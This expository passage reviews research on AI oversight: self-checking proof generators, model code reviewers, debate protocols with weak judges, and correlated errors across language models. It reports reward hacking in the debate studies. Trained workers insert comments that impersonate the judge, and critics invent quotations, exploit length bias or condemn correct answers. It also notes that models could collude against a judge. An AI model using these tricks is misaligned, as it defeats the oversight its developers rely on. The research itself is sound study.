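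The proof-writing model, called the generator, also had to review its own work. When the researchers simply asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They then trained it on this reward, leaving aside a check on the format:

reward = 0.76 · (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 · (accuracy of the self-score) · (quality of the self-review)

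The accuracy of the self-score is 1 minus its distance from the verifier's score. If the self-review gets full marks for quality whenever the two scores agree, the rewards are:

| Actual proof | Verifier's score | Generator's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Wrong, but the verifier misses the flaw | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, but the verifier misses the flaw | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

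The formula rewards the generator for reporting a flaw only if the verifier also finds it. When the verifier misses a flaw, the generator gets a higher reward for calling the proof correct than for reporting the flaw.

As the generator's proofs became harder to mark, the researchers automated the marking. They ran the verifier many times on each new proof and had the second verifier vote on whether each reported fault was real. If enough confirmed analyses agreed on the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no run produced a confirmed fault, it received full marks, a score of 1. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human marking entirely. Repeated runs help with faults that the verifier misses by chance, but if it misses a fault every time, a wrong proof gets full marks and the next verifier learns from that label. Shao and colleagues report that the automated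 labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks.

For competition problems, the final model started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each. It then rewrote the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians marked the highest-scoring proofs:

- On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved five of the six problems.
- On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and got partial credit on another.
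- On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120. The best human score was 90.

The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified real faults in its own proofs. The marks are good evidence that the method works because they came from people rather than the verifier. Human judgement otherwise entered the process only through the early expert scores, the expert grades for the verifier's analyses and the later quality checks. But the three competitions have only 24 problems in total, so a rare flaw that the generator and verifier share could easily go undetected.

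### Model reviewers for everyday code

Programmers usually submit a change for review before merging it, which means adding it to the shared code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a model that reviews these changes at OpenAI. By October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. They gave up some recall for precision, because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. The value they assign to a comment is:

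P(correct) · (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − P(incorrect) · (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a comment takes 5 minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another 10. If catching a real bug saves an hour, the comment is worthwhile when it has more than a 21% chance of being right. If catching the bug saves only 10 minutes, the chance has to be above 75%. Checks used to train a coding model need a different balance, and Trębacz and colleagues put catching as many mistakes as possible ahead of avoiding false alarms.

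A GPT-5 reviewer found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run programs than when it saw only the code change.

OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. Authors changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by the company's coding agent, compared with 53% on changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that the model isn't escaping its own checks. But the figures cover only the comments the reviewer made, so they are weak evidence about the bugs it missed.

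The test on known bugs is more relevant. The reviewer consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in model-written code, and its recall on model-written code fell faster when it had less computation. A shared blind spot would produce this pattern, though the model's bugs may simply be harder to find.

Later benchmarks compare model reviewers with human ones. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that review tools found only about 40% of the issues that people had raised.

 

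*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tests review agents on 1,800 tasks and counts only bugs. The best agent's top five comments included 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before the code was merged and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards. The second figure shows that a critic can find many flaws that people miss at first, though the test excludes bugs that nobody has found yet.

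A comparison of reviewers should count their mistaken criticisms as well as measure their recall. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate instructions can make a model criticise correct code more often. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) therefore has separate measures for the share of comments that are useful and the share of known defects found, and *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) counts the errors a reviewer introduces as well as those it fixes.

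The best models come close to human markers on narrow questions. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, asked models whether long records of coding work met individual criteria. They averaged accuracy on the criteria the work met with accuracy on those it didn't. The best model scored 89.4%, and human markers averaged 90.5%. One criterion required an assistant to keep its hidden instructions private. The assistant refused to reveal a password-like key but quoted the hidden rule against revealing it, and the model judge wrongly approved because the key was safe.

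### When the author and the critic miss the same flaw

A model can catch some of its own errors without any change to its parameters. *VeriHarness* (2026) attributes this to differences between the task of writing an answer and the task of checking it. A critic can compare several attempts and investigate where they disagree, concentrate on one claim, look up evidence that the answering model never consulted, or follow a checklist written by people.

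Checking the code in a new conversation also helps. In the test by Sion and April, tests from the model that wrote the code caught 85.1% of the planted faults, and the same model in a new conversation caught 95.4%. For example, the code correctly recognised a repeated payment request after the user had logged in again, but the original tests never covered that case. The one model from another company did no better than the original tests, but it may just have been worse at this task.

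A fresh conversation doesn't help if the critic picks up the author's misunderstanding. If an author misreads the specification, its program and its explanation can agree and both be wrong. Sion and April guarded against this by having the verifier write its first tests before it saw the code. Their builder never misread the specification, so they couldn't measure how much this precaution helps. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* does report cases where reviewers trusted a misleading description of a change.

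Other experiments ask models for verdicts instead of written criticisms, and compare self-checking with checking by another model. Lu and colleagues measured how much more often answers were right if a checker had accepted them than if they were unchecked. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from unrelated models. Recent reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, possibly because they had already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% from two older families.

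In *Verification Mirage* (2026), every model that checked answers to questions about medical images was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even though it wasn't told which model wrote it. The analysis adjusts for how readily checkers accept each model's errors. It also adjusts for how lenient each checker is, because a lenient checker would often approve its own errors as well as other models' errors.

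The critic's ability also matters, and a different model is not always a better critic than the model whose work it checks. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5 caught a smaller share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematical errors than of its own, and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify either model's errors.

Song (2026) tested written reviews in *When Does a Second Model Help?* Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts and planted 150 errors in them. A new Claude session found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 found by both. Together they found 85, or 56.7%, whereas two Claude reviews found 42.7%. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 pieces where every review succeeded, they found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82. The mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews may therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being a better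 reviewer rather than from its being a different model.

Claude and GPT-5.4 both missed 65 errors. If their individual miss rates had been the same but their misses had been independent, they would both have missed about 54. GPT-5.4 did worse on the errors that Claude had missed, missing 69% of them compared with 57% of all the errors.

These counts are approximate. Song used a program to match comments with planted errors, and the program could credit a comment just for pointing to the right line. It may also have undercounted the errors Claude found, because many of Claude's reviews were in English while the error descriptions were in Korean.

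*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human inspection, but acknowledges that a model family may overlook the faults it tends to write. Its main remedy is to require approval from several agents, possibly based on different models. In Song's test, requiring both reviewers to approve would still have missed 65 of the 150 planted errors.

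## Does debate protect a weak judge from stronger models?

A critic can persuade a reader with an invented objection if nobody replies to it. In debate, two models argue against each other in front of a judge and training rewards each for winning, so either can challenge the other's false claims. Debate has helped weak judges in some experiments, and in a 2026 Google DeepMind study it largely stopped a worker from exploiting its judge. But it also rewards the critic for misleading the judge when that helps it win.

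### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate for questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss. The model trains by debating itself (self-play), and once trained, it can answer questions without a debate.

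"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a judge deciding where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The Alaska side points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali side replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge needs to hear only a single line of argument, in which each side gives its best reply, rather than every argument about both places.

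Debate can settle questions far beyond the judge's ability. Suppose a debater claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the judge can only add and test one number at a time. The debater must also say how many of the primes are in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to the total. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, and the opponent picks that half. The debater then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 splits, the dispute is about a single number, which the judge can test.

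Irving and colleagues express this in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need. A judge limited to polynomial time, roughly a practical amount of computation, can check proposed solutions to problems in the class NP. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a practical amount of memory, however long it takes.

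The proof also needs a judge that makes no mistakes. With real judges, the method depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues said has to be tested in each setting. In their small test, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When debaters competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal, its accuracy with six pixels rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not fake any.

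### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the prime number debate, the opponent always knows which half is wrong. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested debate with people in every role and found that in ordinary arguments the opponent often doesn't know which part is wrong. A dishonest debater can make what they call an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

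Suppose a false conclusion rests on 100 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't tell which step is wrong. If it picks a step at random for the judge to check, that step will be sound 99 times out of 100, and the false conclusion will go unrefuted. The judge can't solve this by rejecting every long argument in which nobody finds an error, because some of those arguments are sound.

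Debaters often can't spell out every step of an argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may be able to carry out a calculation that is far too long to write down in steps a person could check. The debate can then follow only one path through the argument, and the flaw may be elsewhere.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the game so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw:

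1. A prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. An estimator gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks the claim on which it thinks the estimator is most wrong.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for the judge to check.

An estimator that can't find the bad step can give each of the 100 steps a probability of 99% and still doubt the conclusion. If the prover can't find the bad step either, it can't reliably pick a step where 99% is badly wrong.

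The guarantee for honest provers holds only if their arguments are stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims barely affect the probability of the larger one. A chain of 100 independent steps is not stable, because raising the probability of each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the probability that the whole chain holds from 37% to 90%. An honest prover therefore needs a more stable argument, and some true claims may not have one.

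One way to make an argument stable is to support each smaller claim with several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that the judge cannot verify that the evidence is independent, and *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* examines this weakness. If the pieces share an error, the vote can fail, as voting among the missile programs sometimes did. The post's author does not work on debate and says that no specialist has checked the analysis.

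In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play the prover-estimator game on reading questions about long passages. The prover and estimator were separate copies of a model with 1 billion parameters, and stronger models checked the simplest claims. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, while the prover barely changed and received mostly negative rewards. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did little better. In a sample debate, the smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and the estimator gave almost every claim a probability near 50% even though it could read the passage.

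Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that are good in theory don't ensure that training will produce good strategies. The warning is fair, but their results are almost no evidence about obfuscated arguments, because they did not measure obfuscation and their models were too weak to construct coherent arguments, let alone deceptive ones.

### Early experiments and hidden texts

Several experiments between 2022 and 2024 used QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts. Parrish and colleagues (2022) showed people short debates and found no significant improvement in their answers. Michael and colleagues (2023) let the debaters quote from a text that the judge could not read. In this setup, debates between skilled people helped judges more than consultancy, in which a single debater argues for an answer unopposed. Debates between GPT-4 models did not help judges more than consultancy did.

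Khan and colleagues (2024) had more success with language models, again hiding the text from the judge. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested tasks, including mathematics and programming, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On these tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate's advantage on reading questions shrinks when the judge can read the text. Part of the benefit therefore came from debaters finding the relevant passage, not from better checking. A real quotation gives the judge evidence that neither debater wrote. When the judge already has all the evidence, debate has to help in some other way.

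### When the judge can see everything

Elasky and colleagues tested this with 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The same strong model played both worker and critic. The worker produced an answer, the critic chose whether to agree with it, and both then argued their case to a weaker judge. In the consultancy baseline, the worker defended its answer without a critic.

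In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to a judge's performance on right answers and on wrong ones. They report that a judge that always agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 would have been 60.8% accurate but scored only 0.378 out of 1 on this measure.

The table shows how many points debate added to this score, which has a maximum of 100. It also shows how often a review of the judges' correct verdicts found that they had worked through the problem themselves.

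| Task | Worker and critic | Judge | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked the work, consultancy | Judge checked the work, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
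| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, it reduced false acceptances by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed false rejections. The critic gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program would fail. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions for the judge but was still too large to be chance.

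In all three of these pairings, but in neither of the other two, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said instead of just summarising it. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues can't separate the effects of these two conditions from that of general ability, because the pairings that benefited were also the most capable.

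A judge can appear to check the arguments and still just follow the critic. With a critic in the debate, judges in the successful pairings scored within 3 points of the critic. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is probably because the questions the critic gets wrong are harder, but Elasky and colleagues think the judge was likely "just rubber stamping". They also note that judge and critic always came from the same developer and may fail on the same questions, in which case the judge would pick up the critic's errors along with its skill.

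In June 2026 they added mathematics, bringing the total to eight pairings, five of which showed gains. One of the new gains depends entirely on the choice of baseline. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.682 with consultancy and 0.746 with debate, but 0.750 when it saw only the answer. Hearing the worker defend itself lowered the judge's score, and adding the critic only brought it back to about where it had been. On code and logic, the three pairings that gained also did much better with debate than with the answer alone.

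When the judge was marking finished answers, further rounds of argument after the critic's independent opening statement made almost no difference. In those three pairings, the judge gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether it saw the whole debate or just the answer and that opening statement.

### People as judges of a debate

Carro, Mester and colleagues studied people who already had an opinion in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They chose little-known topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft, and recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs about each. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one. Each person chose between the two statements before and after reading the debate.

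The study had 507 participants across five versions of the experiment. When individuals judged a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Combining several people's verdicts after the debate, with more weight given to confident ones, produced an accuracy of 65.3%.

The individual result is encouraging but modest, because random guessing would score 50%. The debate group happened to start below 50%, so more than half of its gain only brought it up to that level.

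Debate had mixed effects on model judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models had little to gain because they already knew most of the facts. The debates corrected people's mistakes more reliably than models' mistakes, but even after its drop, Claude Sonnet 4 was far more accurate than the human judges.

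Carro and colleagues also instructed some model judges to hold a true or a false belief and had them discuss the debate in groups. Groups of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly less accurate after discussion, while accuracy in groups drawn from different models rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. In the groups of copies, outnumbered judges switched to the majority view more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

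A debater may also win through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had models debate who committed the crime in four detective stories with known solutions. They then rewrote one side's arguments in a manipulative style, using jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or heavy emphasis on what the judge had heard early on. The manipulative side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others.

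Each of 369 people judged one debate. The manipulation moved verdicts towards the side using it by an average of 8.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 14.2. The four styles had similar effects, but no single style's effect was large enough to rule out chance. Only 30% of people correctly identified the manipulative side, and they were less likely to believe it.

The 8.6 points may overstate the effect of a typical manipulation, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges. They also never let both sides use such tactics, in which case the effects might have cancelled out. But training a model to win debates would select tactics in a similar way, since it strengthens whatever sways the judge.

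Speaking order seemed to matter even more. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was fixed for each story, so the two stories in which that side spoke first may have been easier.

### Training a worker against a critic and a fixed judge

Elasky et al., Carro et al. and Liu et al. used debaters that had already finished training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer et al. trained a model through debate and measured whether it learned to solve problems or to fool the judge.

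The worker was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The problems were competition mathematics with known answers. By itself, the judge could solve about two-thirds of them. The worker started slightly below that level but soon overtook it. Training with debate worked as follows:

1. The worker writes a solution, after reasoning that nobody else sees.
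2. The same model, acting as critic, reads the solution and writes a short criticism.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The worker's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest. If six of the eight votes go to the worker, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles.

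In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. Another comparison used the answer key to set the reward, to show roughly how well the worker could do with a perfect judge. The researchers measured accuracy on problems the model had not trained on.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | What happened after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution only | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
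| Judge sees the solution and a criticism | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the fixed judge and the answer key. The gain of two percentage points is small, but preventing the decline in accuracy matters more, because on a task without known answers a developer can't track accuracy to tell when to stop.

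The researchers tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge whose verdicts always match the truth and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to it. The coefficient declined steadily during training when the judge had no critic, but took much longer to decline when it had one.

The transcripts show that the worker in the baseline learned to add comments written as if they came from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its answers contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. In the debate runs, the critic prevented these impersonations, though the worker still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

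Two simpler remedies failed. Having the judge compare pairs of solutions let the worker exploit it even faster. When the worker had to set out its solutions in numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

Some of debate's apparent protection may come from slower training. To keep the two roles stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the worker's solutions. Both changes reduce how much each step optimizes the worker against the judge. A baseline trained at the same pace would show how much of the benefit came from the criticism itself.

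An experiment with a weaker judge gives some evidence that the arguments matter. The researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited it to fewer than fifty words, so it could rarely solve a problem itself. Without a critic, the worker quickly exploited this judge. Adding a critic slowed the exploitation, and letting the worker reply to the critic slowed it further. When it could reply, the worker became almost as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a critic.

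### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early runs without a length limit, its criticisms grew longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long text. In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the worker's accuracy then collapsed. The successful runs limited criticisms to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic for going over. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will probably exploit the judge unless the designers restrict it.

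The limit did not make the critic honest. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But it got no reward for confirming a solution, and by late in training it rarely did so. It sometimes pointed out real gaps and sometimes quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem involved real or complex numbers. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations, falsely accused the worker of misreading the question, and wrote in capital letters.

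Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some of this, because only the worker's first answer matters after training. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the truth. A solution that survives such a critic has to be very convincing. But 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error, so the word limit that protects the judge could also hide real flaws.

The judge seems to be a large part of the problem. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used known answers to train the critic. It learned fairly well when rewarded for correctly saying whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic could often tell what was true but struggled to convince a weaker judge.

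### Why the training experiments differ

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a model through debate on mathematics, but the result was worse for the judge. Their critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In one version, it agreed with the worker and then attacked the solution in its final turn, when the worker could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Yet the worker's answers kept improving and, with the weaker of two judges, ended up better than in training without a critic.

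These findings are compatible, because training compares different answers to the same problem. Suppose the critic's attacks cut the judge's acceptance rate from 80% to 30% for right answers and from 40% to 10% for wrong ones. The judge now rejects most right answers, but it still accepts them more often than wrong ones, so training still favours them. If the critic wins every time, both rates fall to zero and the worker has nothing to learn from. This may have happened in the Google DeepMind runs without a word limit.

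Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the problems. Wells and colleagues used a model that could already solve most of their problems, so they limited its reasoning to leave room for improvement. The Google DeepMind model had more to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions. The critic also had the last word in Google DeepMind's main experiment, so having the last word can't fully explain the difference.

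The research group Arcadia Alignment studied the same question without training a model, in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers, 50 criticisms of each answer and 20 replies to each criticism. The researchers could then choose the answers that a weaker judge rated highest and, separately, the criticisms that most reduced its ratings. On programming problems, choosing the highest-rated answers lowered accuracy. Accuracy did not fall when the judge also saw a criticism of each answer.

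Choosing the most damaging criticisms instead of ordinary ones made no clear difference to accuracy, which suggests that a fixed critic may be enough. However, Kenton and colleagues found in early runs that using a frozen critic was no better than having no critic.

| | Google DeepMind | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Competition mathematics with room to improve | Easier mathematics, with the model's reasoning cut short | 28 programming, puzzle and proof questions |
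| Search pressure | Long reinforcement learning | Shorter reinforcement learning | Picking the best of up to 20 answers |
| Critic | Trained, limited to 50–150 words | Trained, spoke last | Fixed, or picked from a sample |
| Effect on answers | Higher peak and no decline | Better than no critic with a weak judge | Stopped the decline on programming |
| Effect on the judge | Stayed accurate for longer | Rejected more right answers | Harder to fool with wrong programs |

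Results on fixed critics may disagree because the kind of search pressure differs. Picking among 20 answers can exploit only the flaws in those answers. Reinforcement learning can find one trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge, and the model can learn to use it everywhere because it uses the same parameters for every problem. A critic that is still being trained can learn to expose such a trick, while a fixed critic can't adapt to it. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect tricks that carry over between questions. Its sample was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from a better critic.

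In all three studies, the same model wrote the answers and criticised them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try to win, and that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge. Even an honest critic may miss an error that comes from a false belief it shares with the model that wrote the answer.

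## How often do two language models make the same mistake?

Language models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict in nearly every study that has measured this, but the overlap varies widely. On one large set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Three leading models that checked the work of research and coding agents shared only 16% to 21% of their errors. Part of the difference comes from how the researchers measured the overlap.

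### Why raw agreement misleads

Two accurate models agree on most questions just because both are usually right. If each answers 90% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions. If each is only 50% accurate, both are right on 25%. The more accurate pair looks far more alike by raw agreement, although neither pair shares more errors than chance would produce.

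Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A language model gives each option in a multiple-choice question a probability. Observed agreement is how often two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to those probabilities. Chance agreement is what two independent models would reach if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. For questions with k options, it is:

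chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right option, which are close to the models' accuracies. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would. The maximum is 1.

Suppose two models agree on 88% of four-option questions. If each is 90% accurate, chance agreement is 81.3% and CAPA is 0.36. If each is 50% accurate, chance agreement is 33.3% and CAPA is 0.82.

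CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, which some older measures don't. This matters when a checker solves the problem itself and compares results, because it will accept a wrong answer only if it made the same mistake.

A positive CAPA doesn't show why two models agree. The formula assumes that all questions are equally hard and that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. Two models that learned separately would still score above zero if some questions had a wrong option that many models choose, much as the missile programs failed together on the harder inputs.

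### Leniency towards similar models

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether model judges are lenient towards models like themselves. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions from 14 subjects, once with multiple-choice options and once without. From the multiple-choice answers, they calculated each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

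Judges passed more answers from models similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and pass rate averaged 0.84. Differences in ability could explain some of this, because weaker models also tend to be less similar to a capable judge. But with accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice version, with 51% against 41%.

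These results don't prove that similarity causes the leniency. Proving this would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues call an open problem.

Shared errors alone can distort a judge model's scores. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. Wrong answers that matched the judge's own counted as right, so the judge overrated weaker models, especially those from the same developer. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

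A judge is most similar to itself. In a medical evaluation, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges ranked them, by between 0.32 and 2.94 places. But the result depends heavily on the measure. One judge ranked its own answers above 93.7% of its competitors' but had the most negative bias of any judge when the comparison used scores instead of ranks.

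Self-preference is also easy to confuse with poor judgement. A judge that cannot solve a hard problem may accept its own wrong answer only because it would accept another model's wrong answer too. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares a judge's preference for its own wrong answers with its preference for wrong answers from an equally capable model, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

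Similarity also limits what one model can learn from another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger model improved more on tasks where the two were less alike before training. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy.

On average, the larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, although the smaller models that trained them reached only 79.2%. Goel and colleagues also trained copies of the larger models on the true answers. On questions that the smaller models got right and these copies got wrong, the larger models trained by the smaller ones were correct 42.2% of the time. They conclude that the larger models had picked up knowledge that only the smaller ones had.

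### Do stronger models make more similar mistakes?

Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models, most of them through two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and measured how often both chose the same wrong answer. On HELM, Stanford's leaderboard, each question has three wrong options, so random choices among them would match a third of the time. The models matched 60% of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

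The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the share of all their errors that they have in common. According to Gorbett and colleagues, the same study found that pairs of models gave the same wrong answer to 9.2% of all HELM questions and 17.7% of those on Hugging Face.

On Hugging Face, sharing a developer raised the matching rate by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they shared neither. On HELM, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

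Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the others in its group that came from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the rise.

Errors in a test's answer key could explain some of the mistakes that models share. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on about 12,000 questions and found 160 that all of them got wrong. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others, 36 did. At least some of that agreement came from flaws in the test.

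Mistakes in the answer key inflate the measured correlation between models' errors most when the models are accurate. Suppose the key is wrong on 2% of questions, and every model is marked wrong on those. If two models each err on 4% of the other questions, independently of each other, their errors will appear to have a correlation of 0.32. If they each err on 40%, the same key produces a correlation of only 0.03. Goel and colleagues chose tests on which even the best models still made plenty of errors, so the effect on their results is probably small. It is a bigger concern for models that are right more than 90% of the time.

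### Choosing a checker from another family

Designers often choose a checker from a different model family, hoping it will make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Each model judged the same claims from five datasets, which covered simple facts, common misconceptions, reading comprehension, whether one text follows from another, and film reviews. For every pair of models, the researchers measured the share of false claims that both accepted.

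They asked each model whether a claim was true and used the probability of "Yes" in its text output as its verdict. They also trained two types of linear probe to predict from the model's activations whether a claim was true. Mass-mean probes use the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, while logistic probes are standard linear classifiers.

Both models in a pair accepted 9.1% of the false claims with mass-mean probes, compared with 13.3% with text outputs adjusted to say yes equally often. Almost all of the improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy. The overlap expected by chance fell from 9.3% to 5.4% of false claims, while the extra overlap from correlated errors fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on labelled claims, while the text outputs came from models with no training for the task.

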